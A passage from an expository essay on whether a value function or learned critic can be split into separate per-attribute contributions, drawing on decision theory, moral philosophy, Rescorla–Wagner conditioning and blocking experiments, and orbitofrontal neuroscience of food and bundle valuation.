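with one term for each attribute. If k is negative, as it was for the Director, we reverse the sign of every term so that higher still means better. The new scale ranks certain outcomes exactly as U does and has no interactions. In the example with two constants of 0.3, having one attribute scores log 2.33 and having both scores log 5.44, which is exactly twice as much. The 0.4 has disappeared, and each attribute gets half the total.

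A claim that two concepts interact is therefore sometimes about the scale rather than about what an agent prefers. The score a + b + ab has an interaction term, but it equals (1 + a)(1 + b) − 1, so adding 1 and taking the logarithm removes the interaction. The similar score a + b + ab² failed the Thomsen condition, which depends only on ties in the ranking, so no change of scale can remove its interaction.

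The three-concept critic also has an interaction that no ranking-preserving rescaling can remove. A plan with none of the concepts scores 0, and so does a plan with resources alone. The rescaling must keep these plans tied, so in an additive version resources would have to contribute nothing. But adding resources to a plan that finishes the task raises the score from 4 to 10, and the rescaling must keep the second score higher, so resources would have to contribute something. Preferential independence fails because whether resources matter depends on whether the plan finishes the task.

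Whether an investigator should remove an interaction by changing the scale depends on how the agent uses its scores. If the agent knows what each plan will lead to and picks the highest-scoring one, any scale with the same ranking predicts the same choices, so the additive scale is a reasonable one to use for attribution. But many agents average a critic's score over several possible outcomes, and the average of a logarithm can rank plans differently from the average of the original score. The interaction then affects the agent's behaviour and belongs in the report. The choice of scale needs the same care in chess, where a program can express its evaluation in pawns or as an expected result.

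People may also want to know how much better one plan is than another. Measuring this strength of preference requires assuming that an improvement from one level of an attribute to another feels equally large whatever the levels of the other attributes. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds that some published applications justify an additive function by preferential independence without mentioning this assumption. Such a function may rank the options correctly, but a 10-point gap between two options needn't mean a preference twice as strong as a 5-point gap does.

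### Splitting the score into groups

If single attributes won't separate, groups of them may. The three-concept critic's score is the sum of a part that depends on T and R together and a part that depends on O:

U = g(T, R) + 2O

where g is 0 for neither or for resources alone, 4 for the task alone and 10 for both. Pleasing the overseer therefore adds 2 points to any plan, and an investigator can report that figure without qualification. For T and R, the investigator reports the small table g.

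Decision theorists call the condition for this kind of split *generalized additive independence*. Fishburn studied it in 1967, and the computer scientists Fahiem Bacchus and Adam Grove developed it in the 1990s for building utility functions by computer. It requires a person to be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to the outcomes within each group, even if they combine the groups differently. In our example, two gambles must be equally good if they give the same chance to each combination of T and R and the same chance to O.

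If 20 on/off concepts fall into ten separate pairs, each pair needs three numbers, so 30 are enough instead of about a million, one for each possible combination. A single group containing all 20 concepts always works but simplifies nothing, so the method's value depends on finding small groups.

Groups may also overlap, which makes the division of the score between them partly arbitrary. Suppose finishing the task interacted with pleasing the overseer as well as with resources, so that the score needed one table for T and R and another for T and O. The 4 points for the task alone could go in either table, or be split between them, without changing any plan's score. The size of one table's entries therefore means little until the investigator has fixed a convention, such as counting each concept's separate contribution first.

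Keeping every interaction is sometimes better. In another study from Keeney's survey, D. B. Yntema and L. Klem asked 20 US Air Force pilots to judge the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They used the multilinear form, which has a separate term for every combination of attributes, as 4T + 2O + 6TR has one for T and R. With three attributes, the form needs three curves and eight constants. They then tested each pilot's function on 40 pairs of situations and found its predictions satisfactory.

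Keeney also says that additive and multiplicative functions may be good enough approximations where the independence conditions don't hold exactly, and that an analyst can fit different functions to different regions of the domain. A critic might likewise be close to additive over the plans an agent usually considers, but we could infer little from this about its scores for unusual plans.

### Organic unities and contrasting cases

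Philosophers have a related dispute about what makes outcomes good and actions right. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. His main example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought the object and the awareness each had little value on their own, but someone appreciating the object's beauty could be very valuable.

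Moore insisted that the parts keep the same intrinsic value wherever they occur, so the extra value belongs to the whole. Others hold that a part's own value changes with its surroundings. Thomas Hurka distinguished the two views in "Two Kinds of Organic Unity" (1998). For the three-concept critic, Moore's view gives resources a value of 0 in every plan and adds 6 points when they are combined with a finished task. On the other view, resources are worth 6 in plans that finish the task and 0 in the rest. Both views give the same eight scores, so measuring the scores more carefully won't show which is right.

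Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) examines a common method in moral philosophy: judging whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to compare killing with letting die. In one of his cases, Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. In the other, Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. Jones seems to behave no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not in itself matter morally.

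Kagan objects that this inference assumes every factor makes the same separate contribution wherever it appears. If factors combine in some other way, a factor could matter a lot in one pair of cases and not at all in another. Self-defence is a plausible example. Killing an innocent stranger seems worse than failing to save one, but if the person is a murderous attacker, both killing him and letting him die may be permissible. Self-defence would then work like multiplication by zero, and comparing only cases of self-defence would miss the difference between killing and letting die.

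The three-concept critic allows four comparisons that vary only resources. Resources add 6 in the two where the plan finishes the task and nothing in the other two. An investigator who tried only the empty plan and concluded that resources never add anything would repeat the mistake that Kagan describes, as would one who tried only the full plan and concluded that they always add 6.

A defender of the method can still make a narrower claim. If two cases differ in only one factor and deserve different verdicts, the factor matters in that setting, while the same verdict for both shows that there is at least one setting where it doesn't matter. Rachels's pair would then still count against the view that killing is always worse than letting die.

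Another reply is to describe the factors differently. If the factor is "killing someone who isn't attacking you", self-defence no longer changes its weight, and adding up the weights may work again. This is the same strategy as adding composite concepts to Byrnes's model, and it too needs an independent reason to think the new factors are the right ones.

Frances Kamm, in the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996), accepts that a property can have different effects in different contexts, and she changes the experiment. When we let someone die, that person loses only life that they would have had through our help. Kamm adds this feature to a case of killing by imagining a victim who already depends on the killer for life support. She thinks the feature makes the killing easier to justify. On her view, it can therefore matter morally even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, because their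 equal badness may be due to other features their cases share.

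## Animals and people learning the value of compound cues

Kagan and Rachels could vary one factor at a time because they invented their cases. Psychologists who study conditioning have similar control over what an animal learns, because they choose which cues appear together, what follows them and in what order. They can then present one cue alone and measure the response to see how much credit that cue received during learning.

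### One error for every cue present

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for dividing credit. The learner stores a value for each cue, such as a light or a tone, and predicts the outcome by adding up the values of the cues that are present. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by

Δvᵢ = α(r − V)

where r is the outcome, V is the summed prediction and α is a small positive number called the learning rate. Absent cues keep their values. The error, r − V, is the same for every cue on the trial, so what a learner finds out about one cue depends on the others beside it.

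Many critics learn in nearly the same way. A linear critic scores a state by adding up one weight for each feature present. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train critics, changes each of these weights by α(r + γV′ − V), where V′ is the critic's score for the next state and γ discounts it. If nothing of value comes after the reward, V′ is 0 and this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The last layer of a neural-network critic can follow the same rule, though training also changes the features that feed into it.

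Suppose the reward is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and an experimenter trains a light alone until its value reaches 1, then adds a tone. The pair's predicted value is 1 + 0 = 1, so the error is 0 and the tone's value stays at 0 no matter how long training continues. Psychologists call this blocking. If the light and tone appear together from the start, the first error is 1 and both values rise to 0.1. The next error is 0.8 and both rise to 0.18. They end at 0.5 each. The pair is worth 1 after either kind of training, so the experimenter can't tell from the response to the pair how the learner divided the credit.

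If the light and the tone have equal learning rates, training them as a pair never changes the difference between their values. For example, if the light starts at 0.4 and the tone at 0, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If both start at 0, but the light is easier to notice and has three times the tone's learning rate, the light ends at 0.75 and the tone at 0.25.

### Kamin's rats

Leon Kamin discovered blocking before the rule existed. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes his experiments, in which hungry rats learned to press a bar for food. He then gave them a half-second shock at the end of three minutes of noise, light, or both together. Frightened rats press less, so he measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the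 rats stopped pressing during the cue.

| Training, always with shock | Median ratio when tested with the light |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of noise and light | .05 |
| 16 of noise, then 8 of noise and light | .45 |
| 24 of noise | .44 |
| 8 of noise and light, then 16 of noise | .25 |

The rats in the second row had seen the light before eight shocks, yet they reacted to it like the rats in the third row, which had never seen it before the test. The rats in the last row had the same trials as those in the second row, but in a different order, and they feared the light more. Kamin attributes the gap between their .25 and the first group's .05 to the four days between their last trial with the light and the test.

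A companion report, Kamin's *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, found a ratio of .26 after four noise trials instead of 16. The rule predicts this partial blocking when the first cue has been only partly learned. Tripling the number of trials with both cues left the ratio at .45, and swapping the roles of light and noise gave the same pattern.

The pretrained rats did notice the light, contrary to Kamin's first guess. When he first added the light to the noise, the median ratio of 153 rats rose from .02 to .15. In another experiment, he stopped giving the shock once he added the light. After a single shock-free trial with both cues, those rats had a ratio of .31, against .02 for rats that had heard the noise alone without a shock. So the rats could learn about the light quickly when it signalled something new.

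### Failures to replicate blocking

Researchers have since reported blocking in species from snails to humans, but it is less dependable than these reports suggest. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) describes 15 experiments with mice and rats, none of which found a significant effect. Kamin's first group had skipped the first phase, but the control animals in these experiments trained with a different cue in that phase. The combined data were almost eight times as probable if blocking was absent as if it was present, given the paper's assumptions about how large the effect might be.

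The last of these experiments repeated a published study with 60 rats, enough for a better than 90% chance of detecting the original effect. However, the control rats also hardly responded to the test light, which left little response for blocking to reduce and weakens the evidence against blocking. Excluding every experiment in which responses might have been too low or too high to show a difference still gave odds of five to one against blocking.

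In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto replied that ten of the experiments paired cues from the same sense, such as two sounds. He argued that animals tend to treat similar cues as one whole, so less of what they know about the first cue carries over to the pair. Three more had control groups that barely responded. That leaves two surprising failures, both in mice. In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues answered that other laboratories had found blocking with cues from the same sense. They also had training data for five of the ten experiments. Only two of those five showed any drop in responding when the second cue joined the first, and neither drop was significant.

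This second point weakens Soto's explanation, but neither side denies that blocking exists. Soto also points to other evidence for the shared error, including overexpectation, an effect the theory predicted before anyone had observed it. If a light and a tone each reach a value of 1 separately, the pair's predicted value is 2. When the usual reward of 1 follows the pair, the error is −1, and both cues lose value although the reward hasn't changed.

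People sometimes show little or no blocking. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023) reports a small blocking effect among 200 people who judged which cues caused an allergy. In *Attribute Conditioning is insensitive to cue competition* (2025), Quigley, Dymond and colleagues showed people cartoon characters alongside healthy or unhealthy foods. The characters seemed healthier after appearing with healthy food, but a test with 245 people found no blocking. If value spreads between concepts in this way, a redundant concept can gain value that the Rescorla–Wagner rule would not assign to it.

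### Concepts that always occur together

A learner that adds up cue values has good reason to show blocking. The pretrained rats received shocks after the noise alone and equal shocks after the noise and light together. If the noise is worth 1 and the pair is worth 1, the light must be worth 0. The rats trained only on the pair had no evidence about the noise alone, so values of 0.5 and 0.5 fit their experience perfectly, as do 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2.

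The same holds for any critic that adds up concept values. If two concepts never appear without each other in training, adding any amount to one weight and subtracting it from the other leaves every training score unchanged, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The individual weights depend on their starting values, their learning rates and any preference built into the training method, such as a penalty on large weights.

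Suppose every plan that finishes a task also gains resources, and each such plan earns 10 points. A linear critic that starts from zero gives 5 to the task and 5 to the resources. A critic that had already learned to give the task 10 leaves resources at 0, while one previously trained with a reward of 10 for collecting resources gives the task 0. All three score the new plans perfectly, but they would score a plan that finished the task without gaining resources at 5, 10 and 0 respectively, much as Kamin's two groups responded differently to the light. The weights are therefore real facts about each critic, but nobody could work them out from the new training data alone.

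A few exceptions are enough to determine the weights in principle, but learning from them can be slow. In the example of the light and tone at 0.5 each, let the learning rate be 0.1 and let one trial in every hundred present the light alone with the full reward. Only a value of 1 for the light and 0 for the tone now fits every trial. Each light-alone trial raises the light's value, and the trials with both cues then lower both values until they sum to 1 again. Each such cycle removes 5% of the tone's remaining value, so halving it takes about 1,400 trials, whereas the pair's prediction error fell by more than half in the first four trials of training. A critic can therefore predict its usual rewards very well long before its weights for the separate concepts settle.

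### A problem that no sum can solve

In negative patterning, an experimenter rewards a light alone and a tone alone but never rewards the two together. If the pair's value is the sum of the two cues' values, it can't be 0 while each cue has a value of 1. When the three kinds of trial are equally common, the best compromise gives each cue ⅓ and the pair ⅔, so the only unrewarded case gets the highest value.

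A constant value of 2 for the experimental chamber and −1 for each cue would fit all three cases, but it would also give the chamber alone a value of 2, even though animals spend time there with neither cue and no reward. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* notes that humans and animals can nevertheless solve problems of this kind.

One solution keeps the Rescorla–Wagner rule and adds a cue that is present only when the light and tone occur together. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* compares such configural cues to the interaction terms in a regression. Values of 1 for the light, 1 for the tone and −2 for the compound cue give the correct sum of 0 when the light and tone occur together. The compound cue plays the same role as the product TR in the three-concept critic. *SSCC TD* adds the same kind of cue to temporal-difference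 learning.

The number of cues grows quickly, even if the model includes only pairs. In the version that *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* tests, showing two cues in a particular setting produces six cues: the setting, the two original cues and the three pairs that these form. Compound cues also have a separate learning rate, which affects how much credit they receive.

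In John Pearce's 1987 configural theory, animals learn about whole patterns of cues. "Light", "tone" and "light with tone" each have their own stored strength, and the response to a pattern also depends on the strengths of similar patterns. In a common version of the theory, the similarity is ½ between a single cue and a pair containing it, and 0 between two different single cues. Negative patterning can then be produced with strengths of 2 for each single cue and −2 for the pair. The response to the light alone is 2 + ½(−2) = 1, and the response to the pair is −2 + ½(2) + ½(2) = 0.

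The two theories predict the same responses in all three cases, but the stored numbers are 1, 1 and −2 in one and 2, 2 and −2 in the other. An investigator who found the light's stored number in a brain or a critic could not interpret it without knowing how the system combines such numbers.

The theories predict different amounts of blocking. In Pearce's theory, a light with a strength of 1 gives the new light-tone pair a value of ½, so the pair itself acquires a strength of only ½. The tone then gets ¼ from the pair. Without pretraining on the light, the pair reaches a strength of 1 and the tone gets ½. Blocking thus halves the response to the tone instead of removing it, which makes the effect harder to detect in a small experiment.

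Pearce's theory and theories that add up cue values also disagree about a three-cue version of negative patterning, in which single cues and pairs lead to an outcome but all three cues together do not. Pearce's theory predicts weaker responses to pairs than to single cues, because pairs are more similar to the three-cue combination. In *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time*, 36 people who learned to predict a medical symptom responded more strongly to pairs than to single cues, as the additive theories predict, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

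Neither theory fits every case. A simple test is to train two cues separately and then show them together. If their values add, the pair should produce a stronger response than either cue alone. Maes and Krypotos's reply reviews experiments of this kind. In one, pigeons showed this stronger response when the visual cues lasted 30 seconds but not when they lasted 10. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* makes the related criticism that the original rule did not explain which percepts count as elements.

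### When people learn conjunctions

Some tasks force people to learn about combinations. Ballard, Wagner and McClure (2019), in *Hippocampal pattern separation supports reinforcement learning*, used one in which A and B together brought a reward but B alone did not, and C alone brought a reward but A and C together did not. If the cues' values simply added, the first two facts would make A worth 1 and the other two would make it worth −1. Brain scans showed that the hippocampus, a region important for memory, formed distinct patterns of activity for the combinations. Byrnes's composite concepts require this kind of evidence, which identifies a compound unit by something other than its value.

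Studies of hippocampal damage give stronger evidence than scans that the hippocampus helps with such learning, because scans can't show whether its activity is necessary. Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*, found that patients with such damage had difficulty learning which combinations of cues predicted an outcome, whether or not the task involved places. Results in rats are more mixed. Albasser, Dumont and colleagues (2013), in *Association rules for rat spatial learning*, found that rats with hippocampal damage could still tell two digging materials apart. When the correct material depended on a second cue, the damage affected some tasks more than others.

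The value of a combination is usually harder to learn than the values of its separate parts. In *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making* (2023), people learned 91% of the sets in one block of training when each attribute had its own value, but 67% when the value depended on the combination. They later chose correctly 95% of the time in the first case and 89% in the second.

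Duncan, Doll and colleagues (2018), in *More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, found that people learned values for combinations of cues even when learning about the separate cues was more efficient. Activity in the hippocampus tracked those values while people made their choices, and learning about combinations was related to interactions between the hippocampus and the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward.

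Even when the rewards for compound cues are additive, a learner may not store a separate value for each cue. Suppose cues A and B are worth 1 and 2, cues C and D are worth 3 and 4, and each trial pairs A or B with C or D. A learner that memorises the four totals, 4, 5, 5 and 6, will pass every test of additivity on those pairs without storing a value for A. If the reward for A with C then rises to 6, a learner that adds cue values will also begin to expect more from A with D, while one that treats each pair separately will not.

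## How the brain values foods, drinks and bundles with several attributes

Investigators can also look for separate values in brain recordings. If a separate signal tracked each attribute of an option and another tracked the option's overall value, investigators could compare the parts with the total.

Many neuroscientists think that the outer (lateral) part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, represents attributes such as a food's fat content. They think the part nearer the midline (medial), together with the adjoining ventromedial prefrontal cortex, combines these attributes into a single value. Researchers call this value a common currency because it would let someone compare a cake with a book.

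### Nutrients and the value of a food

*Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*, by Suzuki, Cross and O’Doherty, provides some of the main evidence for this account. Participants' beliefs about a food's protein, fat, carbohydrate and vitamin content predicted how much they valued it. A weighted sum of the nutrients was enough to make the prediction, as Motoki and Suzuki (2020) explain in *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*. Brain scans showed that activity in both the medial and lateral parts of the orbitofrontal cortex carried information about a food's value, but only the lateral part carried information about its nutrients. An analysis of the connections between the two parts suggested that the medial part combines the nutrient information.

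A food's value isn't always the sum of the values of its attributes. Motoki and Suzuki describe a later experiment in which foods containing both fat and carbohydrate, such as French fries, had more value than the separate contributions of the two would predict. People may also respond to attributes that they can't report. Zhang and Coppin (2018), in *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices in Obesity?*, note that activity in the ventromedial cortex tracks a food's calorie density even though people are bad at estimating its calories. A list of attributes based on what people believe about a food could therefore leave out one that affects its value.

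The roles of the two areas are less distinct than the standard account suggests. *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* reports that when people tasted foods in a scanner, activity in the middle and lateral orbitofrontal cortex reflected both a food's sliding friction, which affects how it feels in the mouth, and how much money the person would pay for it. The friction signal remained after the researchers removed the part that varied with what people would pay, so the same region seems to represent both an attribute and a value.

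A food's value also depends on how a person thinks of it. In one experiment that Motoki and Suzuki review, people smelled an odour labelled either "cheddar cheese" or "body odor". People rated it more unpleasant when it was labelled "body odor", and activity in the ventromedial cortex changed along with their ratings. This fits Byrnes's view that valence belongs to a thought about a thing rather than to the thing itself.

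### Sums that survive brain damage

If the ventromedial frontal cortex adds up the values of attributes, people with damage there should have trouble adding them. Vaidya and Fellows (2020) review several tests of this idea, including their own, in *Under construction*. In one, patients with this damage chose between made-up objects with several visible attributes. They chose correctly when an object's value was the sum of its attributes' values, but had difficulty when it depended on a conjunction of two attributes. In the three-concept critic, this would correspond to handling the additive terms 4T + 2O but having trouble with the conjunction term 6TR.

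Studies of more familiar things show a similar pattern. When patients chose between political candidates, they relied on attractiveness about as much as other people did but gave less weight to competence. When they judged paintings, they used visual balance normally but gave less weight to emotionality. Vaidya and Fellows suggest that judging how emotional a painting is may require combining the expressions on the faces with the circumstances in the scene. Alternatively, they suggest, the patients may be unable to form an overall idea of the object, so they rely on its separate elements.

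These results suggest that the region helps to build values from several attributes but isn't where the brain adds them up. The damage covered both the orbitofrontal and the ventromedial cortex, so the studies can't show which of the two matters. Lesions can also harm more than the area being tested. Klein-Flügge, Bongioanni and Rushworth (2022), in *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior*, point out that monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions can still change their choices when rewards switch if the lesion spares the nerve fibres next to it. They add that some scientists doubt whether these frontal areas represent value at all.

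### Neurons that follow a monkey's gaze

The scans in these studies measure blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue, each containing a very large number of neurons. If half the neurons in a cube responded to a drink's sweetness and the other half to the chance of receiving it, the cube's overall activity would follow the sum of the two, even though no single neuron combined them. Recording from single neurons can distinguish this case from one where individual neurons respond to the sum.

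Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, made such recordings while two monkeys chose between drinks. Each drink was represented by two bars on a screen, one for its sweetness and one for the probability that the monkey would receive it. Each attribute had five levels, and a bar's colour indicated whether taller meant better or worse. An eye tracker recorded which bar the monkey was looking at.

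An additive rule, with one term for sweetness and one for probability, predicted the monkeys' choices better than a multiplicative rule. This is surprising, because a drink that arrives half the time provides half as much reward on average, however sweet it is. If both attributes have equal weight, the additive rule gives a drink with sweetness level 5 and probability level 1 the same value as a drink with level 3 for both, since 5 + 1 = 3 + 3. The multiplicative rule gives the second drink a higher value, since 3 × 3 is greater than 5 × 1.

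However, the comparison is a weak test of additivity. Perkins and Rich's multiplicative model adds the logarithms of the levels, which turns a product into a sum, as in the Director of Airports' utility function. Both models therefore have a separate term for each attribute and no interaction between sweetness and probability. They differ in whether each step up the scale counts equally or less than the step before.

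The monkeys seem to have compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, at least part of the time. They made more errors when taller meant better for both of one drink's bars and worse for both of the other's, even if one drink was both sweeter and more likely to arrive. They made no more errors than usual when taller meant better for both sweetness bars and worse for both probability bars. If they had been combining each drink's two bars into a total, this second arrangement should have caused the extra errors.

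An additive rule allows this. If drink 1 has sweetness s₁ and probability p₁, both already weighted, and drink 2 has s₂ and p₂, then

(s₁ + p₁) − (s₂ + p₂) = (s₁ − s₂) + (p₁ − p₂)

The left side compares two totals, while the right side compares one attribute at a time. Both always lead to the same choice, but the right side doesn't require a total for either drink. So a monkey can choose as if it were adding up values even if nothing in its brain represents the sum.

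Perkins and Rich recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. This table shows roughly how many of them varied their firing with each quantity at a given moment during the choice.

| What the neuron's activity followed | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Both attributes of the drink the monkey chose | 10% |
| Both attributes of the other drink | almost none |
| One attribute of one drink | 20–30% |
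| The same attribute of both drinks, in the same direction | 15%, soon after the drinks appeared |

Even the neurons in the first row may not have contributed to the choice. Signs of a combined value appeared late and only for the drink the monkey chose, so Perkins and Rich think these neurons reflect the outcome the monkey expected after deciding.

The recordings showed signs of a comparison between drinks only when the analysis took the monkey's gaze into account. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at a bar, neurons tended to fire faster if that attribute was good and more slowly if the same attribute of the other drink was good. When the monkey then looked at the other drink's matching bar, the two effects swapped. The neurons showed no tendency to combine the two attributes of the same drink. At most 10% of neurons passed the statistical threshold for any one attribute in this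 analysis, but the opposing effects also appeared when Perkins and Rich included every neuron.

These findings make a drink's total value harder to read from neural activity. An investigator could write a program that predicts the value by adding the activity of the sweetness neurons to that of the probability neurons, but the program would be doing the addition. To show that the monkey uses the total, the investigator would need other evidence, such as a group of neurons whose activity tracks the total before the choice. The investigator would also need to account for timing, because the same drink's sweetness can raise a neuron's activity at one moment and lower it a fifth of a second later.

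The monkey's brain may still calculate a total elsewhere or in other circumstances. Perkins and Rich note that there is better evidence for comparisons of combined values in the ventromedial cortex, which they didn't record from. In an earlier experiment that revealed attributes one at a time, neurons seemed to combine two attributes of the same option when the monkey saw those two first. The drinks in this task also all had the same two attributes. A monkey choosing between things with no attributes in common can't compare them one attribute at a time, so it might need a total.

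### Instructions that change the weights

People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes. In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, Tusche and Hutcherson (2018) asked 36 people to accept or reject foods. In some blocks they chose as they naturally would, while in others they had to focus on how healthy or how tasty each food was. Tusche and Hutcherson then used each person's choices and reaction times to estimate how much weight that person gave to taste and health.

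| Instruction | Average weight on taste | Average weight on health |
|---|---|---|
| Respond naturally | 0.0163 | −0.0003 |
| Focus on health | 0.0044 | 0.0121 |
| Focus on taste | 0.0167 | −0.0019 |

Suppose a cake is rated one point above neutral for taste and one point below neutral for health. With the natural weights it scores 0.0163 + 0.0003 = 0.0166, which favours eating it. With the weights for the health instruction it scores 0.0044 − 0.0121 = −0.0077, which favours refusing it. The share of healthy choices rose from 44% to 79% when people focused on health.

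In a second task, which used money instead of food, 49 people accepted or rejected offers that paid different amounts to them and to an anonymous partner. When they focused on the partner's feelings, the weight on their own payment fell from 0.0082 to 0.0037, and the weight on the partner's payment rose from 0.0010 to 0.0059.

This partly answers the objection that Byrnes's weighted sum can fit any scores if its weights are free, because we can predict from the instruction which weight will rise before anyone makes a choice. But we don't know in advance how far it will rise. Each instruction also covers a whole block of choices, whereas an interaction within a single plan would require weights that change from one thought to the next.

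Tusche and Hutcherson found information about all the relevant attributes in the ventromedial cortex, and the instructions didn't detectably change it. If the region carried only a total, its activity should have depended much more on health when health had more weight. The instructions did change the information about most of the attributes in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the upper side of the frontal lobe. So detecting an attribute in a region that represents value doesn't show how much that attribute counts towards the choice.

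### What people pay for two things together

Bundles of goods are easier to test than the attributes of a drink, because people can price each item separately and then price the bundle, whereas nobody can buy sweetness without a drink. Cross, Webb and O’Doherty (2025), in the preprint *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, asked 14 people how much they would pay for snacks, meals, books, phone chargers and similar items, and then for pairs of them. Each person had $20. At the end, the researchers picked one trial at random, and if it was a pricing trial, they also drew a random price. If the person's bid was at least as high as that price, the person bought the item or pair at the drawn price. This rule makes it best to bid exactly what something is worth to you.

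If values simply added, an extra dollar on the price of either item would add a dollar to the price of the pair. In fact it added about 73 cents. The fitted formula was

pair = 0.83 + 0.73v₁ + 0.73v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the prices in dollars that the person gave for the separate items. Two $6 items come to $9.59 instead of $12. Two $1 items come to $2.29, which is more than their sum.

The formula probably exaggerates the discount, because bids are noisy. A very high bid is often for an item that the person overvalued at that moment. They will then bid less for pairs that include the item than you would expect from that bid, even if the true values add up perfectly. This noise lowers the slopes and raises the constant. Averages mostly avoid the problem because high and low errors cancel out. The average bid was $3.34 for a food and $5.96 for a pair of foods, which is 89% of twice the single-food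 average ($6.68). The figure was 75% for two non-food items and 81% for a food with a non-food item. Pairs therefore seem to be worth less than the sum of their parts, but for foods the average shortfall is about 11%. Some of that shortfall could be due to the order of bidding, since each day people bid on all the single items before the 210 pairs.

Curved formulas fitted the bids better than a straight line. The best was divisive normalization, in which a signal is divided by a quantity that grows with the total input:

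pair = a + b(v₁ + v₂) / (σ + v₁ + v₂)

Here a, b and σ are constants. If, for illustration, a is 0, b is 20 and σ is 10, two items worth 5 each give 20 × 10/20 = 10. Two items worth 10 each give 20 × 20/30 = 13.3, so doubling the items' values raises the pair's value by only a third. Neuroscientists have found this kind of compression in many parts of the brain. It lets neurons represent a wide range of inputs within their limited range of firing rates.

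The formula isn't additive, but it ranks pairs exactly as addition would, so a change of scale removes the interaction. Differences between kinds of item are harder to remove, because pairs with the same sum get different prices. For two items that cost $3 each, the fitted lines give $5.60 if both are foods, $5.03 if one is, and $4.60 if neither is, and no function of the sum alone can produce all three. The slope was lowest, at 0.61, for two copies of the same item, presumably because a second phone charger, for example, is less useful than the first.

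The same people then lay in a scanner and chose between an item or pair and a fixed amount of money. Cross and colleagues found no area that represented the value of only pairs or only single items. A program trained to predict the value of single items from activity in several prefrontal areas could also predict the value of pairs, and training it on pairs let it predict the value of single items.

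But the scale of the signal changed between single items and pairs. Activity in the ventromedial cortex matched an item's value relative to other single items, or a pair's value relative to other pairs, more closely than it matched the price in dollars. Single items and pairs appeared in random order, so the brain must have switched scales from one trial to the next. Cross and colleagues can't tell whether divisive normalization causes the switch or whether the brain adjusts to the wider range of prices for pairs.

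A changing scale can reverse the apparent effect of adding an item. Suppose the signal is the number of standard deviations by which the price a person would pay exceeds the average, calculated separately for single foods and pairs. Single foods had an average of $3.34 and a standard deviation of $3.30, so a $5 food gives a signal of about 0.5. Pairs had an average of $5.96 and a standard deviation of $4.44, so if adding a second food raises the price to $6, the signal falls to about 0.01. The person would pay a dollar more for the pair, but an investigator who subtracted one signal from the other would conclude that the second food had lowered the value.

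### When a second good thing lowers the value

In that example the person still prefers the pair, and only the brain signal falls. In *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017) found that the preference itself can reverse. They taught four monkeys that one picture led to a fruit they liked a lot, another to a vegetable they liked less, and a third to both. The monkeys chose the fruit over the vegetable 97.5% of the time and both foods over the vegetable 92.5% of the time. But when the choice was between the fruit alone and both foods, they chose both only 18% of the time. They ate both foods when they got them, so they weren't ignoring the vegetable.

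An additive rule could explain this if the vegetable had a negative value. Papageorgiou and colleagues tested that possibility with juice. When monkeys could accept an offer or skip the trial, they accepted the better juice 92% of the time, both juices together 88% of the time, and the poorer juice 77% of the time. The poorer juice was therefore worth having, yet adding it to the better juice made the offer less attractive. Reaction times followed the same order, averaging 921 milliseconds for the better juice, 1,004 for both and 1,122 for the poorer one. The time for both was close to the midpoint of the other two.

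The psychologist Norman Anderson had used the same kind of test with people in the 1960s. He gave them lists of adjectives describing a person and asked how much they would like that person. Some lists contained only very favourable adjectives, and others contained the same number of these plus some mildly favourable ones. The mildly favourable adjectives should raise the ratings if people add the adjectives' values, and lower them if people average the values. The ratings were lower, which supports averaging. However, four very favourable adjectives produced higher ratings than two, which a simple average can't explain.

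Anderson's solution was to include the person's initial impression in the average:

value = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

where s₀ is the initial impression, the other s terms are the values of the adjectives, and each w is a weight. Suppose every weight is 1, the initial impression is 0, a very favourable adjective is worth 10 and a mildly favourable one is worth 4. Two very favourable adjectives give 20/3 = 6.7, and four give 40/5 = 8. Two very favourable and two mildly favourable ones give 28/5 = 5.6. So adding more of the same can raise the value under either rule, and only the mildly favourable adjectives tell the rules apart.

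The formula also fits the monkeys' choices. If the fruit is worth 10 and the vegetable 4, with the same weights and starting point, the fruit alone scores 5, both foods together score 4.7 and the vegetable alone scores 2. Papageorgiou and colleagues then let the monkeys eat their fill of vegetables before a test. If that reduced the vegetable's value from 4 to 1, the score for both foods would fall to 3.7. The monkeys did choose both foods even less often than before, 5% of the time.

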